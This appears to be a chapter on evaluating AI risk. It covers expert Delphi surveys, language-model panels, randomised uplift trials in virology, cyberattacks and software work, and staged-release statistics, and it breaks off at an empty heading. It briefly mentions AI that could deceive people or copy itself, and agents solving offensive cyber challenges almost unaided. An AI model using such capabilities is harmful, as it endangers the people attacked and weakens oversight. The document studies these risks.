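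Delphi panels nearly always move closer together. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that in most of RAND's experiments the spread of answers was wide at first and shrank with every round. This convergence doesn't show that a panel is getting closer to the truth. Suppose the true probability in the hospital example is 50%. The first-round estimates ran from 2% to 60%, which included the true value, but by the second round they ran only from 6% to 25%, and the expert who had been closest to the truth had moved away from it.

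RAND, which developed Delphi, also published the best-known attack on it, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the technique with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He concluded that the agreement came from "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also objected to vague questions and snap judgements on complex issues, and found considerable evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of lay people. His main objection was that hardly anyone had checked Delphi results against independent facts. He wanted institutions to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it, though he conceded that he had not proved most of its results wrong.

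Later experiments answer part of this criticism, because they used questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright counted the results. Delphi panels were more accurate than the plain average of people who had no contact with one another in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Against ordinary meetings they won five comparisons, lost one and tied one. (An earlier review by Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, has two ties.)

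If Delphi made no difference, it would be as likely to win a comparison as to lose it. The chance of at least 12 wins out of 14 would then be about 0.6%, so luck is a poor explanation for the first result. The chance of at least five wins out of six would be 11%, so the evidence that Delphi beats ordinary meetings is weaker. Both calculations assume that researchers were as likely to publish losses as wins. The earlier review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

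Sackman's worry about group suggestion has some experimental support. In two studies, people who answered again without feedback did at least as well as Delphi panels. But the feedback in such experiments was mostly an average without arguments, which puts pressure on people without giving them any information about the subject. In 1996 Rowe and Wright compared three groups: one received no feedback, one received averages and one received other people's reasons. The group that read reasons changed its answers least but improved most in accuracy.

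More rounds do not always improve accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy improved up to the fourth round and then levelled off, while in another it improved up to the third and then declined. The effect also depends on expertise. Computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate from round to round when they estimated facts from their own fields, but less accurate when they estimated facts from other fields.

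These findings justify asking Delphi experts for reasons and stopping after a few rounds. They are much weaker evidence of how accurate a panel will be on AI risk. In many of the experiments, students answered questions about things like the diameter of Jupiter or the result of a college football game. Sackman's demand for an independent check also cannot be met for a catastrophe that has not happened. The better questionnaires he recommended would fix vague wording but would not supply the missing facts.

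### 272 experts on 24 AI risks

The largest Delphi study of AI risk so far is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It covers the 24 groups of risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had catalogued risks without ranking them. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. They answered in three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

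For each risk in their own field, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks. In later rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's answers and each other's anonymous comments, with a summary that a language model had helped to write.

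The scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, infrastructure and the environment. These are the top three levels for three of the areas:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule |

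Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
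| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems become able to deceive people, develop weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states release unsafe systems in a race for advantage.

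The experts expected mitigations to reduce the severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. But they still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five of them more than 10%. These five were the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

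For these ratings, the team defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% exactly on it. The study's supplement gives the second figure as 50%. If 55 of 100 experts chose "highly vulnerable", 40 chose a neighbouring answer and five chose something else, that would be a consensus according to the supplement but not the main text.

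Experts agreed most on extreme ratings. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The 81% is more impressive than it looks, because a rating at the end of the scale has only one adjacent option. Saeri and colleagues say experts diverged sharply on the chances of catastrophe, to which no consensus rule applied.

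### What the 21.5% means

The 95% intervals in the table are narrower than the real uncertainty. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average changes. The interval for dangerous capabilities therefore shows roughly how far the average might move with a different set of similar experts, but it would not reveal an error that most of them share.

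The 21.5% is also an average, so a minority of very worried experts may have raised it. If a quarter of the experts answered 70% and the rest 5%, the average would be about 21%.

A more basic problem is that the catastrophic level combines very different harms. Treating a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally bad implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas LEAP's threshold for a smaller AI disaster implied $2 billion per death. Two experts may both answer 20% when one is thinking of a pandemic and the other of a stock-market crash. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

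Ordinary crime might even reach the financial threshold. The team originally set it at $10 billion but raised it to $100 billion after testers pointed out that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. This left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. At the 2025 rate, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI by victims would total slightly over $100 billion in five years. Only part of this would be due to AI, but an expert who added up losses over the whole period could choose "catastrophic" without imagining any single disaster.

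The order of the risks is also uncertain. The top five differ by only 0.05 points in average severity, and a different group of experts rated each risk, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People often choose a field because it worries them, so a high score may partly reflect who works on a risk. When all 272 experts could name their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked only 20th by severity among the people who study it. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts named them.

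The figures also don't show that any particular safeguard works. The team deliberately kept its description of "pragmatic mitigations" short to avoid anchoring experts on numbers such as a share of GDP, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics about 10 percentage points lower with such mitigations, which shows that they think something useful could be done about it. Reductions may also be larger for the more serious risks simply because those estimates started higher.

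The probabilities of the risks cannot be added together either. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but it would be only 10% if the catastrophes could only happen all together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

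Saeri and colleagues call their figures summaries of expert belief, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, but accept that forecasters might be better calibrated. Yet MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, says that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. The paper supports this with American guidelines on dam safety. But dam engineers can base their estimates partly on records of past failures, and the experts' beliefs about AI lack similar backing. The study is good evidence that specialists are worried about a wide range of risks, but much weaker evidence that the probability of any one of them is 12% rather than 2%.

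### A panel that looked for disagreement

Estimates of risk under mitigations leave open whether the mitigations will happen. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues addressed this question in 2024 with a policy Delphi on European AI governance, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They asked experts to rate separately how likely and how desirable various developments were.

Among the panel, 86% thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it was likely, and 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up. Ojanen and colleagues call this difference between what experts want and what they expect a "desirability-probability gap". Asking about both desirability and likelihood discourages experts from presenting hopes as forecasts, and helps risk assessors avoid assuming that a popular safeguard will exist.

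In their comments, several experts stressed the importance of involving citizens in AI governance, yet the panel put it last when it had to rank priorities. The comments also showed that some experts worried mainly about the power of large companies and other near-term harms, and others about advanced AI escaping control, although their numerical ratings of AI risk were similar.

To keep the EU's AI Act up to date, 84% of the panel considered it important to give enforcement authorities enough resources, compared with 50% for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. And 80% disagreed with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. But only one of the 19 people in that round came from industry, so companies had little chance to argue for it.

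The study departed from the usual Delphi method by letting new people join in the second round and by not sending back the full first-round results for revision. Of the 203 experts invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. The changes brought in more points of view, but nobody could tell from the second round whether an argument had changed anyone's mind, so the study resembles two linked surveys.

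The consensus levels in Ojanen and colleagues' study also need careful reading, because they added up the shares for two neighbouring answers and called a total of 80% or more a high consensus. For example, they report a high consensus of "neutral to unlikely" on whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, but only 41% thought it unlikely, and another 41% chose the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues' rule also accepts neighbouring answers, but it requires most experts to give the same answer.

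### Scalable Delphi: language models as the panel

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, during which AI models can change considerably. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced both the experts and the facilitator with language models. They gave one model five personas, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The estimate of persona *j* in round *r* is

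$$\hat{q}_j^{(r)} = \mathcal{M}\left(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)}\right)$$

where *M* is the language model, *Q* the question, *E* the evidence, *π* the description of the persona and *F* the anonymous feedback from the round before. Because every input is written down, an assessor can change one of them and run the whole panel again.

Most quantities such a panel would estimate have no known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass. The first was accuracy on similar questions that do have answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's score, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while using the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels' estimates correlated with the true scores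 at 0.91 to 0.98.

The second test was whether the estimates depended on relevant evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on two of the benchmarks became negative. It rose above 0.9 when the panel was given both the agents' names and the benchmark's name. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, so the panel's estimates depended heavily on the model's existing information about other AI systems. That information may not help with a question about criminals or governments.

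Neither test provides much evidence about the Delphi procedure. For the benchmark questions, the five personas answered once, without feedback or revision. The results show that language models can make good estimates of this kind, but they do not show whether anonymous rounds improve them.

Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three human expert studies with AI panels. In the study on AI-assisted malware, the estimates of two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by only 5 points, and the Claude panel by 12.8. This is encouraging, but the human panels disagreed so much that they don't set a very demanding standard.

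In the second study, on ransomware, the AI panels were close to the experts on probabilities but not on counts, such as the number of criminals who would attempt an attack. Their ransom estimates were also much lower than the experts'. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the amount paid is $550,000. Most of the AI personas multiplied the two figures to get $165,000 per successful attack, but the question was only about victims who pay. After the question was reworded, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An assessor could use an AI panel to find ambiguous questions before paying human experts to answer them.

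The third study used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both AI medians were about 65 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz also gave observations published after the original study to the GPT-5.1 panel, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening the human experts for such an update would have taken far longer. In all three studies, the AI panels agreed with people most on questions close to known baselines and least on distant extrapolations, which include many of the questions that matter most for AI risk.

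The greatest weakness is that personas played by the same model give similar estimates. In the ransomware study, they differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Replacing the security specialists with five identical superforecaster personas changed the malware estimates by no more than 3 points on average. Asking one model to play five experts is thus close to asking one expert five times, and the panel's agreement is a poor guide to how certain the answer is.

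On the benchmark questions, the ranges the personas considered plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the spread of first-round answers and disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty.

Human and AI panels are both limited by having to estimate quantities nobody has measured. In the malware study, the panels started from a 25% chance that attackers would succeed without a language model and had to judge how much a given model would raise that chance. Researchers can measure part of this effect directly by having some people attempt a similar task with an AI model and others without one.

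## Controlled trials: what people do with AI and without it

In a controlled trial, researchers give an AI model to some people but not others, set both groups the same task and compare the results. This is the most tightly controlled kind of field test.

### How a trial works

The comparison is fair only if the two groups start out alike. If participants could choose their group, the most motivated might pick AI, and the effects of their effort would be attributed to the model. Researchers therefore assign people at random, so that the groups differ in talent and motivation only by chance. Statisticians can calculate how big a difference chance is likely to produce.

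In trials about misuse, the comparison group usually has ordinary internet access, because the trials are meant to measure what AI adds to the search engines, textbooks and video tutorials that people already have.

Before the trial starts, the researchers write down which outcome will count as the main one, often in a public register. This stops them from measuring many outcomes and reporting whichever looks best. If AI made no difference and a team tested 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

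The people who score the results should not know which participants used AI, because they might score doubtful cases from one group more generously. Participants always know whether they have AI, so those without it may become discouraged and give up sooner.

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change during a trial, because the company can update it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines, recommends fixing the model version and checking whether people in the comparison group are using AI anyway. For new claims about cause, it also sets a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. If AI had no effect, a result at least as large as the one observed should have less than a 0.5% chance of occurring.

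### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it, though usage varies. OpenAI, for instance, has applied the word to improvements from one model version to the next, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

If a share *p*₁ of the people with AI succeed and a share *p*₀ of those without it, there are two ways to express uplift:

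$$\text{difference} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 3% and one that raises it from 30% to 32% both add two percentage points, but the first triples the rate while the second increases it by only about a fifteenth. The difference between the rates with and without AI gives the number of extra successes in a given number of attempts. The ratio between them is useful for estimating the effect on real attackers whose success rate without AI differs from the volunteers', but only if AI multiplies both groups' rates by the same factor, which may not be true.

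Here is an invented trial with 40 people in each group:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Without AI | 5 | 35 | 12.5% |

The difference is 12.5 percentage points and the ratio is 2. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval of the ratio is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} \times e^{\pm 1.96\,s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

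where *a* and *c* are the numbers of successes with and without AI, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the groups. Here *s* is 0.5, so the interval runs from 0.75 to 5.3. The data are compatible with a model that cuts people's chances by a quarter and with one that multiplies them by five. For the difference, the interval runs from −4 to +29 points.

People for and against releasing this model could both cite the trial truthfully, one side reporting no statistically significant uplift and the other that success doubled. With 400 people per group and the same success rates, the interval for the ratio would shrink to between 1.5 and 2.7, which excludes 1, so the uplift would be statistically significant. When success is rare, the number of successes matters more than the number of participants, because 1/*a* and 1/*c* dominate the formula. Researchers can therefore learn little from even a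 large trial if the task is very hard.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A researcher who co-authored the trial that followed, writing for METR (2026), recalls that nobody knew whether the model's ability would help a beginner do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools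 blocked.

The participants worked alone on five tasks. Three of these together modelled the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a safe substitute for a dangerous virus. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Staff scored coded samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

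The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a forecasting exercise in which specialists and superforecasters predicted that 27% of beginners would succeed with AI and 12% without it. How wrong they were about AI depends on the measure. The 15-point difference they expected is outside the interval calculated from the trial's counts, roughly −10 to +7 points, but the ratio they expected, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but the trial is much weaker evidence that they overestimated how far AI multiplies a beginner's chances.

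Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

In the secondary results, more people succeeded with AI than without it in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. But excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives, since they may have quit for different reasons in each group.

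Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps.

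Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Within the AI group, heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Wrong advice from the models was probably a larger obstacle than it had seemed, and lack of hands-on skill a smaller one. Many readers had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can learn from text, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) completed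 the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, which puts the completion rate among people with such a plan at 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift if somebody repeats the trial, but the trial would have to be repeated to measure it.

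### Digital tasks, cyberattacks and stronger models

The measured uplift from AI is already large on tasks that involve no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts without it.

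*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from this contrast that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But the two ratios measure different things. Getting four times as many correct answers doesn't mean that four times as many people would finish a project, since a project can fail at any step.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. A trial measures a model and its user together, so it can understate what the model could do for a more skilled user.

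*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, which ran it with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants, half of whom had AI, tried to complete three chains of attack on practice systems. The uplift in completing whole chains was mostly too small to be statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

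Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave them enough basic skill, or enough encouragement, to continue. If so, chatbots might increase the number of people who attempt attacks. A trial cannot measure this effect because researchers ask every participant to try.

In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI had at least one request refused. Hong and colleagues had removed such obstacles from their biology trial. Their result is therefore closer to what the underlying model could give if its safeguards failed, while RAND's is closer to what an unskilled user gets from a product with safeguards in place.

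Within months, the RAND team gave the same challenges to AI agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used two of Anthropic's 4.6 models with Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. The agents' instructions contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

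This was not a controlled trial, because it had no participants or comparison group. They were hardly needed, because if nearly everyone fails a challenge without AI and software completes it almost unaided, the uplift for anyone who can install the software is obvious. It is uncertain how well these results carry over to real targets. The practice systems had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be strengthening defenders too.

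So stronger models overturned the practical conclusion of the cybersecurity trial soon after it ended. For laboratory biology, the evidence is still indirect. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus on paper, to test whether the company's new model, Beam, helped them more than the existing Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, citing the small sample and one extreme result. Those limitations make the result uncertain, so they can't support a finding of no effect. Comparing two models also can't show how much either adds to an internet search, only which one helps more. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

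### Software developers who thought AI made them faster

METR's trial of experienced software developers is the best-known trial to contradict what nearly everyone believed. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, most of them an hour or two long. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Randomizing tasks instead of people let METR compare each developer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers mattered much less.

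Becker, Rush and colleagues published the result in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had also asked for predictions:

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists, before the trial | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, before the trial | −38% |
| The developers, before the trial | −24% |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
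| Measured | +19% |

AI made the developers slower, with a 95% interval of +2% to +39%. Fortune reported that the result surprised Becker and Rush as well as the developers. The developers' error is more striking than the experts' because they still believed AI had saved them time after months of using it in the trial. People's own reports of whether AI helps them are evidently a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

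The finding rests on only 16 people working on code they already knew thoroughly, so AI had less to add. The confidence interval only just excludes zero, so the result would not meet the 0.5% significance standard for new claims.

It also aged quickly. The data came from February to June 2025, and in August METR began a new trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results came out in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval −38% to +9%) and the new developers 4% less (−15% to +9%). These results alone do not prove that anything had changed, because the old and new intervals overlap. METR still thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, and that the new trial underestimated the speedup.

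METR's reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, AI cuts the trial's total from 16 hours to 14, a measured saving of 12.5%.

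An outside analysis of METR's data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks, but 12% for those that developers had expected to go much faster with AI.

METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, in early 2026, about the effect of AI on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR (2026) explains that people may use AI for tasks that would have taken a long time but are not worth much, such as making an elaborate chart of their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, reported the smallest gains of any group.

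In November 2026, METR ran a trial in which all participants used AI. Each had eight working hours to make the same program run faster and was randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design avoids the problem of volunteers who are reluctant to work without AI, but it measures only the gain from one generation of models to the next. To estimate the total effect of AI, a risk assessor would have to multiply the results of a chain of such comparisons, and the errors in each would accumulate.

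### Why results depend on the setting

A model that helps one group of people with one task may do little for another group or another task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of model, users, task and setting, not about AI in general. People also use the AI they are given more in some settings than in others.

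If an AI tutor raised the scores of every student who used it by 0.25 standard deviations, its average effect in a trial would still depend on how many students used it. In a school where teachers built the tutor into their lessons and all the students used it, the average gain among students with access would be 0.25 standard deviations. In a school where use was optional and only a fifth of the students used it, the average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations.

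The difference between having AI and using it also matters for misuse. A criminal who has decided to use AI resembles a student in the first school, so the average effect of access among half-interested volunteers may underestimate how much AI would help him. But the biology trial showed that more use does not guarantee more success. It would also be risky to apply a result from undergraduates in a Massachusetts laboratory to an armed group.

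### What a trial cannot reach

Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that bias the estimate in both directions. Hong and colleagues' participants worked for an hourly wage and were not allowed to study the subject at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend years on it, recruit a trained biologist or pay for help. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to hide from the police. According to the METR post on the biology trial, nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate the real effect. This trial also tested only novices. Trials of what AI adds to a team of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

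Researchers also have to replace the harmful task with a safe one, for example by having participants attack a practice network instead of a hospital's, or work with a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. The safer they make the task, the more they may remove of what makes the real one hard, such as obtaining restricted materials or getting past an alert defender.

Controlled trials are also slow compared with the pace of AI releases. The biology trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Medicine has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers studies of language models in health care and finds that the median randomised trial tested a model that had come out 21 months earlier. For preprints, which are papers that researchers post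 before peer review, the median was three months.

The METR post proposes large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. If a trial shows more uplift than those tests suggested, the company can tighten its safeguards. This works for models that stay on the company's servers, but not for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Rare harms are out of reach for a simpler reason. If a harm affects a share *p* of users, the number of participants needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one case is about

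$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, show heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, a trial would need about 2,000 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. A group of 77, the number who had AI in the biology trial, would have an 11% chance. Showing that AI had caused the attachment would take far more people, because some in the comparison group would be lonely or unwell too. Drug regulators keep monitoring medicines after approving them because trials can miss rare harms that affect many people once a medicine is widely used.

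Some trials would be wrong to run at any size. No ethics board would let researchers ask people to build a real weapon, or assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might make them worse. Other risks can't be tested this way because there is no comparison group. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to a race for more powerful AI, and a chatbot that changes how a whole country gets its news will also affect people who never use it.

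## Tests and monitoring in real use

Some harms that are too rare or too widespread for a controlled trial appear only in real use. In an operational field test, people use an AI system in its normal setting for their own purposes while someone records the effects. The users, their problems and the consequences are real, but there is often no comparison group, so it can be hard to tell which effects the AI caused.

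### From a few users to everyone

AI companies widen exposure to a new system step by step, as drug developers do with a new medicine, but less strictly. A few dozen volunteers take the medicine first, mainly so that researchers can find a safe dose. Several hundred patients follow, and then often several thousand in trials large enough to show whether the medicine works. If a regulator approves it, doctors prescribe it to far more people, many of them older or sicker than the trial participants, and report suspected side effects.

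| Drug development | AI counterpart | People exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Small first trials | Internal use, then alpha or beta tests | Staff, then volunteers |
| Larger trials | A/B tests, which give a new version to a random sample of users; staged release | A growing share of users |
| Surveillance after approval | Usage monitoring and incident reports | Everyone |

Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report. Bounty hunters look for failures on purpose, so their reports show that a failure is possible but not how often ordinary users run into it.

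In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company with 500 million users starts with 1% of them, and the model seriously harms one user in 100,000. The first stage would harm about 50 people, while a full release would harm about 5,000. Starting small prevents the additional harm only if someone notices the 50 cases among five million users and the company waits long enough for problems to appear before widening access. Emotional dependence, for example, may take months to develop.

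Even the first step can reveal problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

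A regulator decides whether a medicine may go on general sale, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. They also keep updating their models after release, and each change makes earlier experience a less reliable guide.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the first 3,000 sessions with a new model pass without a harmful event. If each session independently has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of such a clean record over *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

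$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It rearranges the formula for the size of a trial. For 3,000 sessions the bound is about 1 in 1,000, but even a rate that low can mean many incidents if people use the system often enough.

| Sessions without harm | 95% upper bound | Harmful events this allows in a billion uses |
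|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The bound is not an estimate. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 clean sessions cannot show that.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every harmful event. If they notice only a share *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*nd*). With *d* at one in ten, 3,000 clean sessions rule out only rates above 1 in 100. The rule further assumes that the sessions are independent. If 100 people have 30 sessions each and the danger depends mainly on the person, as it might with a chatbot that feeds delusions, the evidence is closer to 100 observations than to 3,000, and the bound is about 3%.

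### The GPT-4o update

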